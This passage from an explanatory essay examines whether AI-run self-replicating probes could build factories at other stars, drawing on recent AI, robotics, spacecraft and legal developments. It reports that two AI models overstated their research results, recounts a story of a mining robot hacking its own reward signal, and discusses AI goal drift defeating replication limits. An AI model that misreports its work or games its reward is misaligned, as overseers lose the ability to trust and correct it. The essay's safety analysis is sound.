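- **Explorer:** carries out a mission that people planned in advance, in a star system that they have already studied from afar. It can make spare parts from stored plans.
- **Philosopher:** plans its own research in unexplored surroundings and tests its own hypotheses. It can use local materials to a limited extent, for instance to build copies of itself.
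- **Founder:** uses local materials on a large scale, for instance to prepare a habitat for people.
- **Ambassador:** handles a first meeting with an alien intelligence.

A probe that settles other systems must deal with the unexpected as well as the Philosopher does and build industry on the same scale as the Founder. It doesn't need to prepare a home for people or talk to aliens, and it needs to do original science only where that helps it build.

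Hein and Baxter describe the Explorer's workshop in terms of von Neumann's constructor, a device that builds whatever its instructions describe. An Explorer can build everything in its fixed library of instructions, but it is stuck if no design there suits the local ore. A probe that can write new instructions could design the larger aluminium motor.

To compare probes, they borrow a measure of intelligence from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It adds up an AI's expected success over many surroundings and goals, after weighting each by how much it counts:

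score = sum of (weight of surroundings × weight of goal × expected success)

Suppose a specialised AI succeeds at 95% of its tasks on familiar kinds of asteroid and 5% on unfamiliar ones, while a more adaptable AI succeeds at 70% on both. If nine asteroids in ten are familiar, the specialist succeeds at 86% of its tasks overall and the adaptable AI at 70%. If only half are familiar, the specialist's success rate drops to 50%, and the adaptable AI is the better choice.

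Hein and Baxter argue that an Explorer's score falls to zero as its surroundings become less like the Solar System. This assumes narrowly trained software, so it fits the AI of 2018 better than today's general-purpose models, which can often do a new task after reading instructions. Other star systems may also be fairly familiar, since their asteroids should contain elements similar to those in ours. The greater danger is probably an unfamiliar combination of ordinary problems, such as sticky dust in a worn bearing during a power shortage.

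### Long projects on a computer

Current AI is strongest at work that a computer can check. AI agents, models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math used dozens of agents to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematical theorem whose proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math (2026) reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that the job took 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

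Running a factory would also take many agents working together on one very large project. But Axiom's staff directed the agents, and the proof checker immediately rejected every false step. An asteroid factory would have no such checker for a new alloy, which may look sound for decades before it cracks. A 500-year build would also take about 7,600 times as long as Axiom's project.

AI has done less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, two models that had not seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's gain. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the method. Adapting a smelter to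 unfamiliar ore is similar work, because the AI must decide which experiments to run and recognise a good result.

The first two models also overstated their results. On Earth, a reviewer can catch that. If a factory's AI overstated how well a new seal had performed, the error might not be discovered until the daughter probe tried to start its engine 1,000 years later. A probe's makers could reduce this risk by having separate equipment measure every part and by preventing the AI that designed a part from changing the test. Some risk would remain, because no instrument can measure whether a part will last 1,000 years.

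These results will soon be out of date. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Nobody is about to launch a seed factory, and if progress continued for even a few decades before someone did, the factory's AI would be far more capable than today's. But METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and much of the difficulty at an asteroid is working out what needs to be done.

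### Work in the physical world

Driverless cars have the longest record of AI acting among people and moving objects. The American robotaxi company Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Even so, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway trips nationwide for the second time that year but kept its city service running.

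A very good average can therefore hide poor judgement in rare situations. Waymo could stop the trips and let its engineers look for a fix. At least in its early years, an asteroid factory would meet unusual situations far more often than a taxi does, and it would have to find its own fixes. Its one advantage is that it can usually stop work without getting in anyone's way.

Robots have also become better at handling objects. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence had one robot make espresso for 13 hours and another spend more than two hours folding unfamiliar laundry in a home that was new to it. Both had learned partly from their own practice and partly from people correcting them. The same year, Figure finished an 11-month trial at a BMW plant, where its humanoid robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding.

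Figure reported that the robots placed over 99% of the parts correctly. That is good enough for a supervised production line, but a machine with 1,000 parts would contain up to ten mistakes unless the robots noticed and corrected them. The forearms failed more often than any other part of the robots' hardware, and people repaired them. At an asteroid, other robots would have to make those repairs using forearms of the same design.

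Fanuc's robot factories can run unattended for 30 days, and a 500-year build would last about 6,000 times as long. Those factories also have clean power, standard parts and technicians available afterwards.

Robotic construction in space has only just begun. *A robot just built a structure autonomously in space* (Howell, 2026) reports that a robot assembled part of an antenna in orbit, the first structure a robot has built there without human control. The robot used parts launched with it from Earth. Servicing an existing machine can be harder. In August 2026, NASA and the company Katalyst Space confirmed that a spacecraft newly launched to rescue the Swift space telescope would not be able to raise the telescope's orbit.

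### Spacecraft that look after themselves

In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover completed the first AI-planned drives on another planet. The agency's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to plan them. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then analyzed overhead images, chose points along a route and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

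The two Mars drives that Claude planned for Perseverance covered 210 and 246 metres, according to Particle.news' *Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Mars Drives Using Claude*. JPL tested the commands on a simulated rover, and engineers made small changes before sending them. The second drive took two and a half hours, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude did the route planners' work on Earth, and people checked the result. A probe would have to do both the planning and the checking on board.

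Some smaller tests have taken place on spacecraft. Advanced Space, which operates NASA's small lunar orbiter CAPSTONE, used an onboard neural network to design an engine manoeuvre and a separate onboard program to check it. In 2025, Starfish Space demonstrated a fully autonomous approach to another spacecraft in orbit using a single lightweight camera (Bergin, 2025, *Starfish Space announce Autonomous Rendezvous and Proximity mission success with Impulse Space*).

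Starfish planned to use the same guidance software on its first Otter, a spacecraft for inspecting and servicing satellites. Otter launched on 1 October 2026 on a mission for NASA, but Starfish lost contact while it was still testing the spacecraft's systems. On 3 November, the company announced the end of the $15 million mission. Boyle (2026), in *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission*, attributes the mission's end to a glitch in the fault protection system, the software that detects trouble and switches equipment off or changes its settings. 林 (2026), in *美國太空總署檢視退役衛星任務受挫 太空船失聯凸顯軌道挑戰*, adds that an error in this software kept the radio switched off, so engineers could not restore contact.

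Otter's loss shows how a simple protective rule can disable a spacecraft that may otherwise be in working order. It is not evidence against autonomous navigation, which was never tested on Otter's targets. An interstellar probe could keep working without its radio because it would not be waiting for orders, but the same kind of error in the rules that control its reactor could be fatal.

Faulty protection has ended other missions. NASA lost contact with Lunar Trailblazer, a $72 million Moon probe, a day after its launch in February 2025. Its software had pointed the solar panels directly away from the Sun. According to NPR (2026), a review panel blamed the loss on this error and on "many erroneous on-board fault management actions".

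Unlike Otter, CAPSTONE was able to recover from a software error in 2022. Its radio failed, and the error prevented the fault detection system from restarting the radio. The spacecraft kept its antenna pointed at Earth and its battery charged, and its software eventually cleared the fault.

When something goes wrong, most spacecraft enter a safe mode, in which they shut down everything inessential and wait for instructions from people. A probe 10 light-years away would have to recover on its own. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) shows that a safe mode that stays on once triggered can block a controller that could have recovered. The paper proposes estimating whether the controller will recover by a deadline, and overriding it only if it probably won't. This left the controller 94.5% autonomous and still caught the cases where it failed to recover.

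Other engineers are working on diagnosis. Boeing (2026) has built a prototype AI that can notice odd behaviour, run checks and take safe steps that people chose beforehand. That would suit an Explorer, but a factory will also meet faults for which nobody has planned a response. Some faults give no warning. NASA's MAVEN orbiter was working normally when it passed behind Mars in December 2025, but no signal came when it emerged.

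Even long-running missions rely on experts at home. In November 2026, teams on Earth were investigating separate faults on the rover Perseverance and the orbiter Mars Odyssey. The rover could not use either of the radios it uses to relay data through orbiters, and one of the spinning wheels that turn Odyssey had stopped, according to Jspace News' *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (2026). The rover could still communicate directly with Earth, so its engineers had a way to help.

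### A flight without commands

AstroForge plans to fly Autonomy-1, a direct test of spacecraft autonomy, in early 2027. The spacecraft is meant to complete its mission "without a single command from the ground", according to chief executive Matt Gialich (Wall (2026), *'Without a single command from the ground'*).

Futuro's *Компанія з видобутку копалин на астероїдах* describes an asteroid mining company's plan for an AI system called Solo to make decisions in flight, on top of conventional software that follows fixed rules and physical models. Solo will first fly on DeepSpace-2, the company's next asteroid mission, where it will process real data and make decisions that the spacecraft will not carry out. On Autonomy-1, it will control the spacecraft in Earth orbit and operate a NASA instrument for studying the Sun's influence on space. The spacecraft will send data home so that engineers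 can follow Solo's decisions, but they don't intend to send anything back.

Success would show that an AI can run a simple mission from start to finish. Gialich calls the goal deliberately simple, and the spacecraft will not mine, build or repair anything. If the mission fails, the cause might be the rocket rather than Solo, because Autonomy-1 will fly on the first orbital launch of Stoke Space's Nova.

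AstroForge has reason to want spacecraft that need less help from the ground. The first signal it received from Odin, the probe it lost in 2025, came through an amateur radio operator in Germany with a 22-metre dish. NASA is also developing a navigation system, AstroNav, to make spacecraft more independent of the ground, and plans to test it in lunar orbit in late 2027.

### Surviving 500 years of faults

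Suppose an asteroid factory suffers one fault every ten years that would end the build if nobody repaired it. Over 500 years, it should expect 50. If these faults strike at random, the chance of finishing is

chance of finishing = e^(−number of faults × share not repaired)

With no repairs, this is e^(−50), or about 2 in 10 billion trillion. The next table shows how much repairs help.

| Share of faults repaired | Chance of finishing a 500-year build | Chance of finishing a 5,000-year build |
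|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^−22 | 10^−217 |
| 90% | 0.7% | 2 × 10^−22 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% |

Repairing 99% of faults would help exactly as much as making them a hundred times rarer, but the makers could test repair far more easily. To be 95% confident that fatal faults occur less than once in 1,000 years, they would have to run one factory for about 3,000 years without such a fault, or 100 factories for 30 years. To be equally confident that a factory can repair 99% of faults, they could deliberately cause about 300 and check that it recovers from every one. The test would include only faults that somebody had thought of, so it would overestimate how well the factory repairs unexpected ones, but it would still be much better evidence than a decade of trouble-free running.

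The makers could also divide the factory into workshops that can rebuild one another. Suppose each workshop fails on average once in ten years, and the others take an average of a year to replace it. The build ends only if all the workshops are broken at once. With two workshops, it would have about a 0.05% chance of lasting 500 years. With three, the chance would be 34%, and with four, 88%.

That works only if the workshops fail separately. If one fault in a hundred disabled all four, their chance of lasting 500 years would fall from 88% to about 12%. An AI that controls every workshop could easily cause such a fault, for instance by misreading a test and changing the same setting everywhere. It would be safer to try each change in one workshop first, and to keep an older version of the AI that can undo the change. These precautions would slow improvement, but a few years' delay matters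 little in a 500-year build.

Repairs also depend on parts, and an AI that correctly diagnoses a dead chip may have no way to make another.

### Computers and power on board

Claude ran on Earth when it planned Perseverance's route, because the rover's hardware could not have run Claude. The rover's main computer was designed to withstand radiation and carries out at most about 400 million instructions a second. A leading AI chip from 2022 is roughly 2.5 million times as fast, though the operations are not strictly comparable.

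More powerful computers are starting to reach space. In late 2025, the company Starcloud ran a small language model on one of those 2022 chips in Earth orbit. Gohd (2026) reports in *A supercomputer is about to launch to the moon* that a rover called FLIP is ready to carry the first supercomputer to the lunar surface. Neither mission exposes a computer to anything close to the radiation dose of a 10,000-year flight, and Hein and Baxter describe protecting the AI from radiation as a neglected problem.

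By one estimate, a spacecraft with as much computing power as a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes in 2050 to 2060. The upper end would be much of the mass of a 500-tonne seed factory. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many powers of ten, and an AI may not need to match it to run a factory.

A calculation from present hardware gives a much smaller mass. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, needs about a terabyte of memory if each takes one byte. Sixteen of the 2022 chips can hold that, and they fit in two servers that together weigh about 260 kg and use up to 20 kilowatts. Spares, shielding, cooling and computers for the individual robots would add to this, but the total could still be only a few tonnes.

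In the Sun's asteroid belt, a square of 20%-efficient solar panels 23 metres on a side would supply the 20 kilowatts. At the distance where asteroids might have formed around Proxima Centauri, the square would have to be almost 290 metres on a side. The computers would also need about 36 square metres of radiator at 50°C to get rid of their heat.

Power is scarcer between the stars. The small reactor described earlier averages 78 watts of heat over a 10,000-year flight at 300 km/s. If it turned a quarter of that into electricity, it could run the two servers for about five weeks each century. The AI would have to do all its course checks and repairs in those weeks, and simpler circuits would have to monitor the spacecraft the other 99.9% of the time.

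After arrival, the AI could save power by thinking slowly. A design problem that takes a week at full speed would take about two years at 1% speed, which is short compared with a 500-year build. A furnace or a robot arm needs a response within a fraction of a second, but a much simpler controller can provide that.

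## Copying errors, changing goals and stopping the spread

A chain of 10-light-year hops across the galaxy takes 10,000 generations of probes, and each generation could differ slightly from the last. The stored design can pick up wrong bits. Inaccurate tools can build even less accurate ones. An AI that learns can end up with goals that its makers never gave it. Any of these changes could end a line of probes, and some could make it multiply out of control. The number of generations matters more to these risks than the cruise speed, but the speed affects how much checking a factory can do.

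### How many errors a design can bear

Error catastrophe is the loss of working designs when copying errors build up faster than anything removes them. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, a paper on keeping self-replicating machines under control, quote a formula from biology for the chance that a copy contains no errors:

chance of a perfect copy = e^(−error rate × length of the design)

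For probes, what matters is whether enough daughters still work. If any harmful error stops a daughter from replicating, the line can keep growing only if

offspring number × e^(−harmful errors per copy) > 1

Here the offspring number assumes perfect copying. If it is 2, the line can survive an average of up to 0.69 harmful errors per copy, but if it is 1.1, the limit is about 0.1.

Suppose again that the design fills 10^15 bits. According to Ellery and Eiben, space systems routinely keep errors down to one bit in a billion, which would leave a million wrong bits in every copy. If one wrong bit in a million is harmful, the average copy has one harmful error and only 37% of copies have none. The offspring number falls from 2 to 0.74, so the line dies out.

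### Checking the stored design

Digital data is easy to protect against copying errors. The majority vote that protects stored designs during a flight also works for copying. With three copies and an error rate of p per bit, the chance that any one bit still comes out wrong is about 3p².

A checksum is a short number calculated from a block of data. If the data changes, the number almost always changes. Suppose the factory splits the design into a billion blocks of a million bits and gives each a 64-bit checksum. About a million blocks come out damaged the first time. The factory recopies the blocks that don't match their checksums, which leaves about 1,000 damaged. A second round of recopying leaves about one, and a third probably leaves none. A damaged block has one chance in 18 billion billion of matching its checksum by accident.

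| Protection | Extra storage | Average number of errors left in a new copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 million |
| Three copies and a vote | 200% | 0.003 |
| Checksums and recopying | 0.006% | 0.00000000000005 |

If factories made one copy for each of the galaxy's 100 billion stars, the chance of even one undetected error would be about 0.5%. Checksums only find errors, so the factory still needs an undamaged original to copy from. Error-correcting codes can also repair the original. One code that spacecraft already use adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data, which takes 14% more storage, and can fix up to 16 wrong symbols in each resulting block of 255. Ellery and Eiben recommend combining several layers of such codes with five copies of the design.

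These methods assume that errors are random and that the checking equipment works. They do nothing about a mistake in the original design, or about a change that the AI makes on purpose before calculating a new checksum. A factory will sometimes have to make such changes to suit the local rock.

### Tools that pass on their faults

Physical errors can build up even if the design stays perfect. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology writer Chris Phoenix's example of a badly built robot arm, which tends to build other arms with the same fault. A gauge that is off by 1% would likewise let through parts that are 1% too long or too short, perhaps including the parts of the next gauge.

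Biologists have studied a similar problem in living cells since the 1960s. Ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, are partly made of protein themselves, so faulty ribosomes can build worse ones. In mathematical models, if accuracy is below a critical level, errors grow until the cell can no longer make proteins. If accuracy is above that level, the error rate settles at a steady value, as it normally does in living cells.

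Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that probes would fall below the critical level. His model has two formulas:

condition after n copies = q^n

build time = k ÷ (condition − lowest workable condition)

Each copy keeps a share q of its parent's ability to function, and k sets the overall pace of building. Kowald assumes that each copy loses 5% of its parent's ability (q = 0.95), that replication stops when ability falls to 10%, and that the first build takes 500 years (k = 425). His probes fly at 0.01c between stars 5 light-years apart.

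The probes take 29,000 years to spread over the first 100 light-years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100, because worn-down factories build more slowly. After 45 generations the factories can't build at all, and the expansion ends 225 light-years from home. Without errors, the probes would have got that far in 45,000 years.

The result depends heavily on the 5% loss, which Kowald chose for illustration. The next table keeps his other assumptions.

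| Loss per copy | Generations before replication stops | Greatest distance from home |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 light-years |
| 1% | 230 | 1,150 light-years |
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 11,500 light-years |
| 0.01% | 23,000 | 115,000 light-years |

Kowald calls this a toy model and agrees that engineers could in principle build a probe that never runs down. He argues that they wouldn't want to, because high accuracy means rejecting more parts and building more testing equipment, which slows replication. People who live for a few thousand years at most would rather have quick results from nearby stars than a probe that still works after 10,000 generations.

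This argument is about motives, and it is weakest for slow probes. Anyone who launches a probe at 30 km/s has already accepted a 100,000-year flight. Doubling a 500-year build to improve quality would lengthen the full cycle of flight and construction by only 0.5%. At 0.01c it would add a third, which is more serious but hardly decisive for people who want to settle the galaxy.

Ellery replied in 2025 that error-correcting codes would prevent an error catastrophe, and that precise measurement and calibration would keep manufacturing accurate. The codes don't answer Kowald, whose probes break down "without a single bit being changed". Calibration does, if it removes enough of the error that each generation inherits:

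error in the copy = new error + share inherited × parent's error

If each generation of robots adds an error of one micrometre and inherits half of its parent's error, the total never exceeds two micrometres. If it inherits all of its parent's error, the total reaches 45 micrometres after 45 generations. If the tools also exaggerate the inherited error by 10%, the total after 45 generations is 0.7 millimetres, enough to ruin a bearing.

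A factory can set some of its measurement standards without copying them from its parent. It can measure length against the wavelength of light from a known kind of atom, and check its thermometers against the melting points of pure metals. It can make a flat surface without a flat one to copy by grinding three plates against one another in pairs. These methods should work at any star, though nobody has tested whether a factory could use them to renew all its instruments.

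### An AI that learns

A checksum can confirm that an AI's software is the same as when it left home, but only if the AI hasn't changed it by learning. Ellery and Eiben propose fixing the connection strengths in a replicator's neural networks so that it can't learn at all. They acknowledge that even the simple circuits they have in mind need some adjustment, because no two are built exactly alike. An AI that has to adapt a factory to unfamiliar rock would need to learn far more.

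The makers could let each probe's AI learn during the build but have it load every daughter probe with the original software and a written record of what the parent had discovered. That would stop most changes from building up inside the AI. The record could still influence what the next AI does, and after a few generations most of the record would come from other machines. Even unchanged software may behave differently in situations its makers never tested, and they have no reliable way to read an AI's goals from its stored numbers.

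A story by David Eubanks, quoted by a reader on Centauri Dreams, describes one way goals could fail. A robot that mines asteroids receives an internal reward for the ore it produces. It improves its own software until it learns to write the reward signal directly, and then has no reason to mine.

A fault that stops a probe from replicating would die with that probe, but a change that makes a probe replicate more would spread. If a variant averages three successful daughters and the normal probe averages two, descendants of one variant will outnumber those of one normal probe by 58 to 1 after ten generations, as long as there are unsettled stars within reach. This is natural selection, which happens whenever inherited differences affect reproduction, even if no one intends it. Ellery and Eiben suggest designing replicators so that every mutation makes them fail and none is passed on. That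 might be possible for stored instructions, but it would be very hard for everything an AI might learn.

### Probes that hunt other probes

Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand argued in 2005 that some mutated probes would stop exploring and prey on the rest. Wiley reports an extended version of their argument, in which a food web of probes might develop in one part of the galaxy and spread no further because the probes would be occupied with hunting and escaping.

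Wiley replies that the hunters could not catch the settlement front. They would have the same engines as their prey, as Nicholson and Forgan also point out, and would also have to stop to replicate. The prey would be heading away from home in every direction.

This fails if hunters can build faster, which is plausible because the probes they hunt contain refined metal and finished chips. Suppose hunters need 250 years to build a daughter probe instead of 500, and start 100 light-years behind the front. By the simple formula for front speed, they would catch up in about 75,000 years if all probes flew at 0.01c. At 30 km/s it would take about 400 million years, because build time matters little at that speed.

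Studies of what would happen next mostly use the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists developed for animals such as foxes and rabbits:

growth of prey = a × prey − b × prey × predators

growth of predators = c × prey × predators − d × predators

Here, a is the birth rate of the prey, d is the death rate of the predators, and b and c measure how often predators catch prey and how much they gain from it. When prey are plentiful, predators multiply until prey become scarce. The predators then starve and the prey recover. The two populations can also hold steady at d ÷ c prey and a ÷ b predators.

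*Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) applied these equations to a network of stars, with probes moving between them and a limit on how many each star could support. Some populations rose and fell, while others settled at fixed levels. In either case, predation would reduce the number of prey, but large numbers could still survive across the galaxy.

In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022), Chen, Ni and Ong changed the model. They reason that engineers would design probes to recognise even mutated relatives as their own kind, so a predator could appear only after a mutation broke that recognition. The original probes would no longer recognise the predators either, and could prey on them in return.

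Both models start with predators that already work. To become a predator, a mining probe would have to find other probes, disable them and take them apart, and a few random copying errors are very unlikely to provide all those abilities. An AI that changed its goals could design the equipment it needed. It would have little reason to hunt other probes for raw material, since an asteroid belt like the Sun's contains as much mass as nearly 5 million billion 500-tonne factories, but it might hunt them for chips it couldn't make.

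The equations also allow fractions of a probe, so a population that falls to a thousandth of a probe at some star can recover in the model, although a real one would be extinct. Predators could therefore clear individual star systems more easily than the models suggest, though neighbouring factories could resettle them.

### Sagan and Newman's warning

In 1983, Sagan and Newman answered Tipler by arguing that no prudent civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because any species able to build them would see the danger to itself and everyone else. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) summarises their calculation that, if the number of probes grew exponentially, the descendants of a single one could turn the whole mass of the galaxy into copies of themselves within 2 million years. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* reports that Sagan and Newman also suggested some civilisations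 might build machines to hunt down other civilisations' probes.

Slow probes could not consume the galaxy in 2 million years. In that time, a probe would get at most a fifth of the way across the galaxy at 0.01c, and would travel only 200 light-years at 30 km/s. Sagan and Newman also assumed much faster replication than Tipler did, according to Centauri Dreams.

Their warning is more convincing for a single star system, where distance doesn't slow the growth. If a 500-tonne factory and its copies doubled their total mass every 50 years and could use any rock, they would consume the Sun's entire asteroid belt in about 2,600 years. With NASA's one-year build time, it would take just over 50 years. The greatest danger to the makers would therefore come from testing the machines at home. Anything that a faulty factory 10 light-years away sent back at 0.01c would take at least 1,000 years to arrive.

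Tipler had already accepted that mutation was a risk, but thought designers could make any altered probe unable to reproduce. Wiley supports him by comparing mutation to cancer. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, roughly 100,000 times the number of copies needed to reach every star in the galaxy, and many people never get cancer. But this is evidence of a low risk only if a factory can copy itself as reliably as a cell does, which nobody has shown.

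Wiley also argues that if we can't imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans turning into a cancer on the galaxy, we shouldn't expect equally intelligent probes to do so. This is less reassuring than Wiley intends, because few human institutions have kept the same goals for even 1,000 years. A parent probe could inspect its daughters before launch, but it could not correct later changes in them or their descendants.

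Knowing the danger may not stop a civilisation from building self-replicating probes. One reader of Centauri Dreams points out that people built nuclear weapons despite the danger to themselves. A civilisation could also respond to the risk by building probes with limits. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* predicts that advanced AI will choose slow replication that others can audit, for this reason.

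### Limits that have to survive copying

Human cells usually stop dividing after about 50 divisions, partly because the caps on the ends of their chromosomes get shorter each time. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes a similar counter for robots. The memory that holds the design would have a tail of blank cells, and a factory would have to physically remove one before each round of copying. Its copies would inherit the shortened tail. With two offspring per generation, copying would stop after 13 generations, having produced about 1.5 million machines.

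Ellery calculates that 24 generations could produce 424 billion machines, more than one for each star in the galaxy. But 24 hops of 10 light-years reach only 240 light-years from home, and there are about 130,000 stars within that distance. Crossing the galaxy would require a limit of at least 10,000 generations, which would hardly restrain a faulty factory multiplying in one asteroid belt. A generation limit therefore suits a programme meant to stay near home. A rule of one factory per star would suit a larger programme better, but the probes would have to keep obeying it.

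Allowing two offspring per generation takes a second counter, and Ellery warns that if that counter fails, the factory could replicate without limit, like a cancer cell. As a backup, he proposes a stored computer virus that disables the factory's neural networks if the factory starts a third offspring.

Most faults make a probe less likely to reproduce, but a fault in the counter that limits copying makes it more likely to. Once the counters in all the normal lines run out, only the lines with broken counters will still be growing. If one copying in a billion breaks the counter, a programme of 1.5 million machines has about a 0.15% chance of producing such a line, while a programme of 100 billion would produce about 100 of them. Adding a second limit that fails just as rarely would cut that expected number from 100 to one ten-millionth, provided that nothing can break both limits at once.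 An AI able to redesign a motor might well be able to break both.

Withholding a physical material is harder to get around. For a lunar factory, Ellery and Eiben would supply sodium and chlorine only from Earth, and tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium only from a central store on the Moon. Ellery accepts that this would not work for interstellar probes. Asteroids contain chlorine and nickel, for example, and no one could control a supply light-years away.

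Makers could instead leave the factory unable to produce some complex part, such as a computer chip, so that copying stops when its supply of such parts, called vitamins, runs out. A random copying error can't create a chip plant, though an AI might design one given centuries. Partial replication is a stricter limit, under which the first factory at a star could build mines, telescopes and ordinary probes, but new seed factories would have to come from home. That would be much safer, but the settlement could no longer spread by itself.

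Nobody could recall the probes, but the makers could require permission for each new launch. A factory 10 light-years away would wait 20 years for an answer, a small part of a 500-year build. If no answer came, it would not launch any probes. The permission codes would have to resist forgery for thousands of years, and the AI would have to keep requiring them. Requiring permission would also give up one of the main benefits of an early launch, because the spread would end if the civilisation at home collapsed.

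*There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020) describes a hypothetical network of alien probes, already in place, that destroys any civilisation that settles even one other star. There is no evidence of such a network, and probe makers could not rely on it to stop a runaway probe. Ellery and Eiben doubt that anyone can fully control machines that learn and evolve, and warn that "partial control is no control" because it gives a false sense of safety.

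### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for all their country's activities in space, including those of private companies and other groups. Article VI requires the government concerned to give private missions "authorization and continuing supervision". A state that launches an object is liable for damage the object causes to other countries, and the state that registers the object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Governments must also avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, and consult other countries before an activity that could seriously interfere with theirs.

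More than 110 countries have joined the Outer Space Treaty, including all the main space powers. It doesn't mention self-replication, and its drafters had in mind spacecraft that people on Earth could track and command. The continuing supervision it requires means little for a probe whose replies take decades to arrive. The United States would be responsible for Fermi Explorer throughout its trip to Alpha Centauri, which would take about 80,000 years.

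Under the treaty, being in space doesn't change who owns an object, even one built on another world. But liability falls on the state that launches an object, arranges its launch or provides the territory or facility for it. If an AI builds a daughter probe from rock around another star and launches it from there, lawyers could argue either way about whether any state on Earth has launched it. Under a separate 1972 convention, a state pays for damage in space only if it or people it is responsible for were at fault. Fault would be very hard to prove for a copying error 40 generations after the first launch.

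A country can also leave the treaty by giving one year's notice. A government has the most control over a self-replicating probe before it authorises the first launch, when it can still require tests, set limits or refuse permission.

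## What the absence of alien probes says about the idea

If slow self-replicating probes are practical, other civilisations could have built them long before us. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, and probes flying at 30 km/s could cross it in about 300 million years. Even at about 17 km/s, similar to Voyager's speed, they could have reached every star within 2 billion years, by the astronomer Jason Wright's calculation in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). Alien probes should therefore be here already, yet nobody has found one, which may mean that the idea doesn't work.

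### Hart's and Tipler's arguments

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, argued as follows:

1. If other intelligent species had arisen in the galaxy, they would eventually have learned to travel between stars.
2. They would then have colonised the galaxy in a tiny fraction of its age.
3. They are not on Earth now. (Hart calls this "Fact A".)
4. So they don't exist.

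Hart rejected four other explanations of Fact A. Interstellar travel might be too difficult, but he calculated that a fusion ship could reach 0.1c and stop by carrying about nine times its own weight in fuel. Aliens might have visited and left, but then every later visitor would have had to leave too. They might have set out too recently to arrive, but at 0.1c they would have needed only about 2 million years, 1/5,000 of the galaxy's age. They might have no interest in space, or might destroy themselves first. Hart objected that such an explanation has to hold for every species at every time, and a civilisation devoted to contemplation in 600,000 BC may have other interests a thousand years later.

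Slower travel hardly weakens the argument about timing. If other civilisations launched probes at random times over the past 5 billion years, 94% of them did so more than 300 million years ago, early enough for probes at 30 km/s to have crossed the galaxy.

Tipler's 1980 argument replaces Hart's colonists with machines:

1. A species able to communicate between stars would eventually build a self-replicating machine with roughly human intelligence.
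2. Such machines could colonise the galaxy cheaply, in less than 300 million years.
3. At least one species would launch them.
4. None are in the Solar System.
5. So no such species exists.

People usually call this problem the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues over lunch where everybody was. Scientific American's *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox* credits Hart and Tipler instead.

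Tipler concluded that no aliens exist. If he is right, the absence of their probes is no evidence that self-replicating probes can't work. Ellery agrees with him in *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence*, arguing that humans are already developing self-replication, so aliens would have managed it if they existed. But someone who is confident that aliens exist can conclude from the absence of probes that the machines don't work.

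### Freitas's reply

Freitas (1983), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System*, replied that nobody has established that the Solar System is empty of probes. The argument from absence assumes that probes would come here, would still be here, and would have caught our attention. Any of these could be false. Replicating probes might build their factories at lifeless stars and send only small, non-replicating observers to a system like ours, and there might be no reason for those observers to signal their presence.

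Even a factory might leave little trace. Freitas's fuelled probe weighs about 10 million tonnes, so ten copies would use up an asteroid about 400 metres wide. "We'd never miss the mass", he writes. A slower probe might carry a 500-tonne seed factory, and ten of those would weigh only as much as an asteroid 15 metres across.

Tipler's partial answer was that a probe built to make contact could make itself impossible to overlook, for instance by putting a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across into orbit. Hart's objection also applies to silent probes, because any reason for silence would have to apply to all of them. But a small object in a large Solar System is hard to find whatever its purpose, and an old one is even harder to find. Impacts destroy most metre-sized boulders on the Moon within about 300 million years, so a probe that broke down there a billion years ago would probably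 be in pieces.

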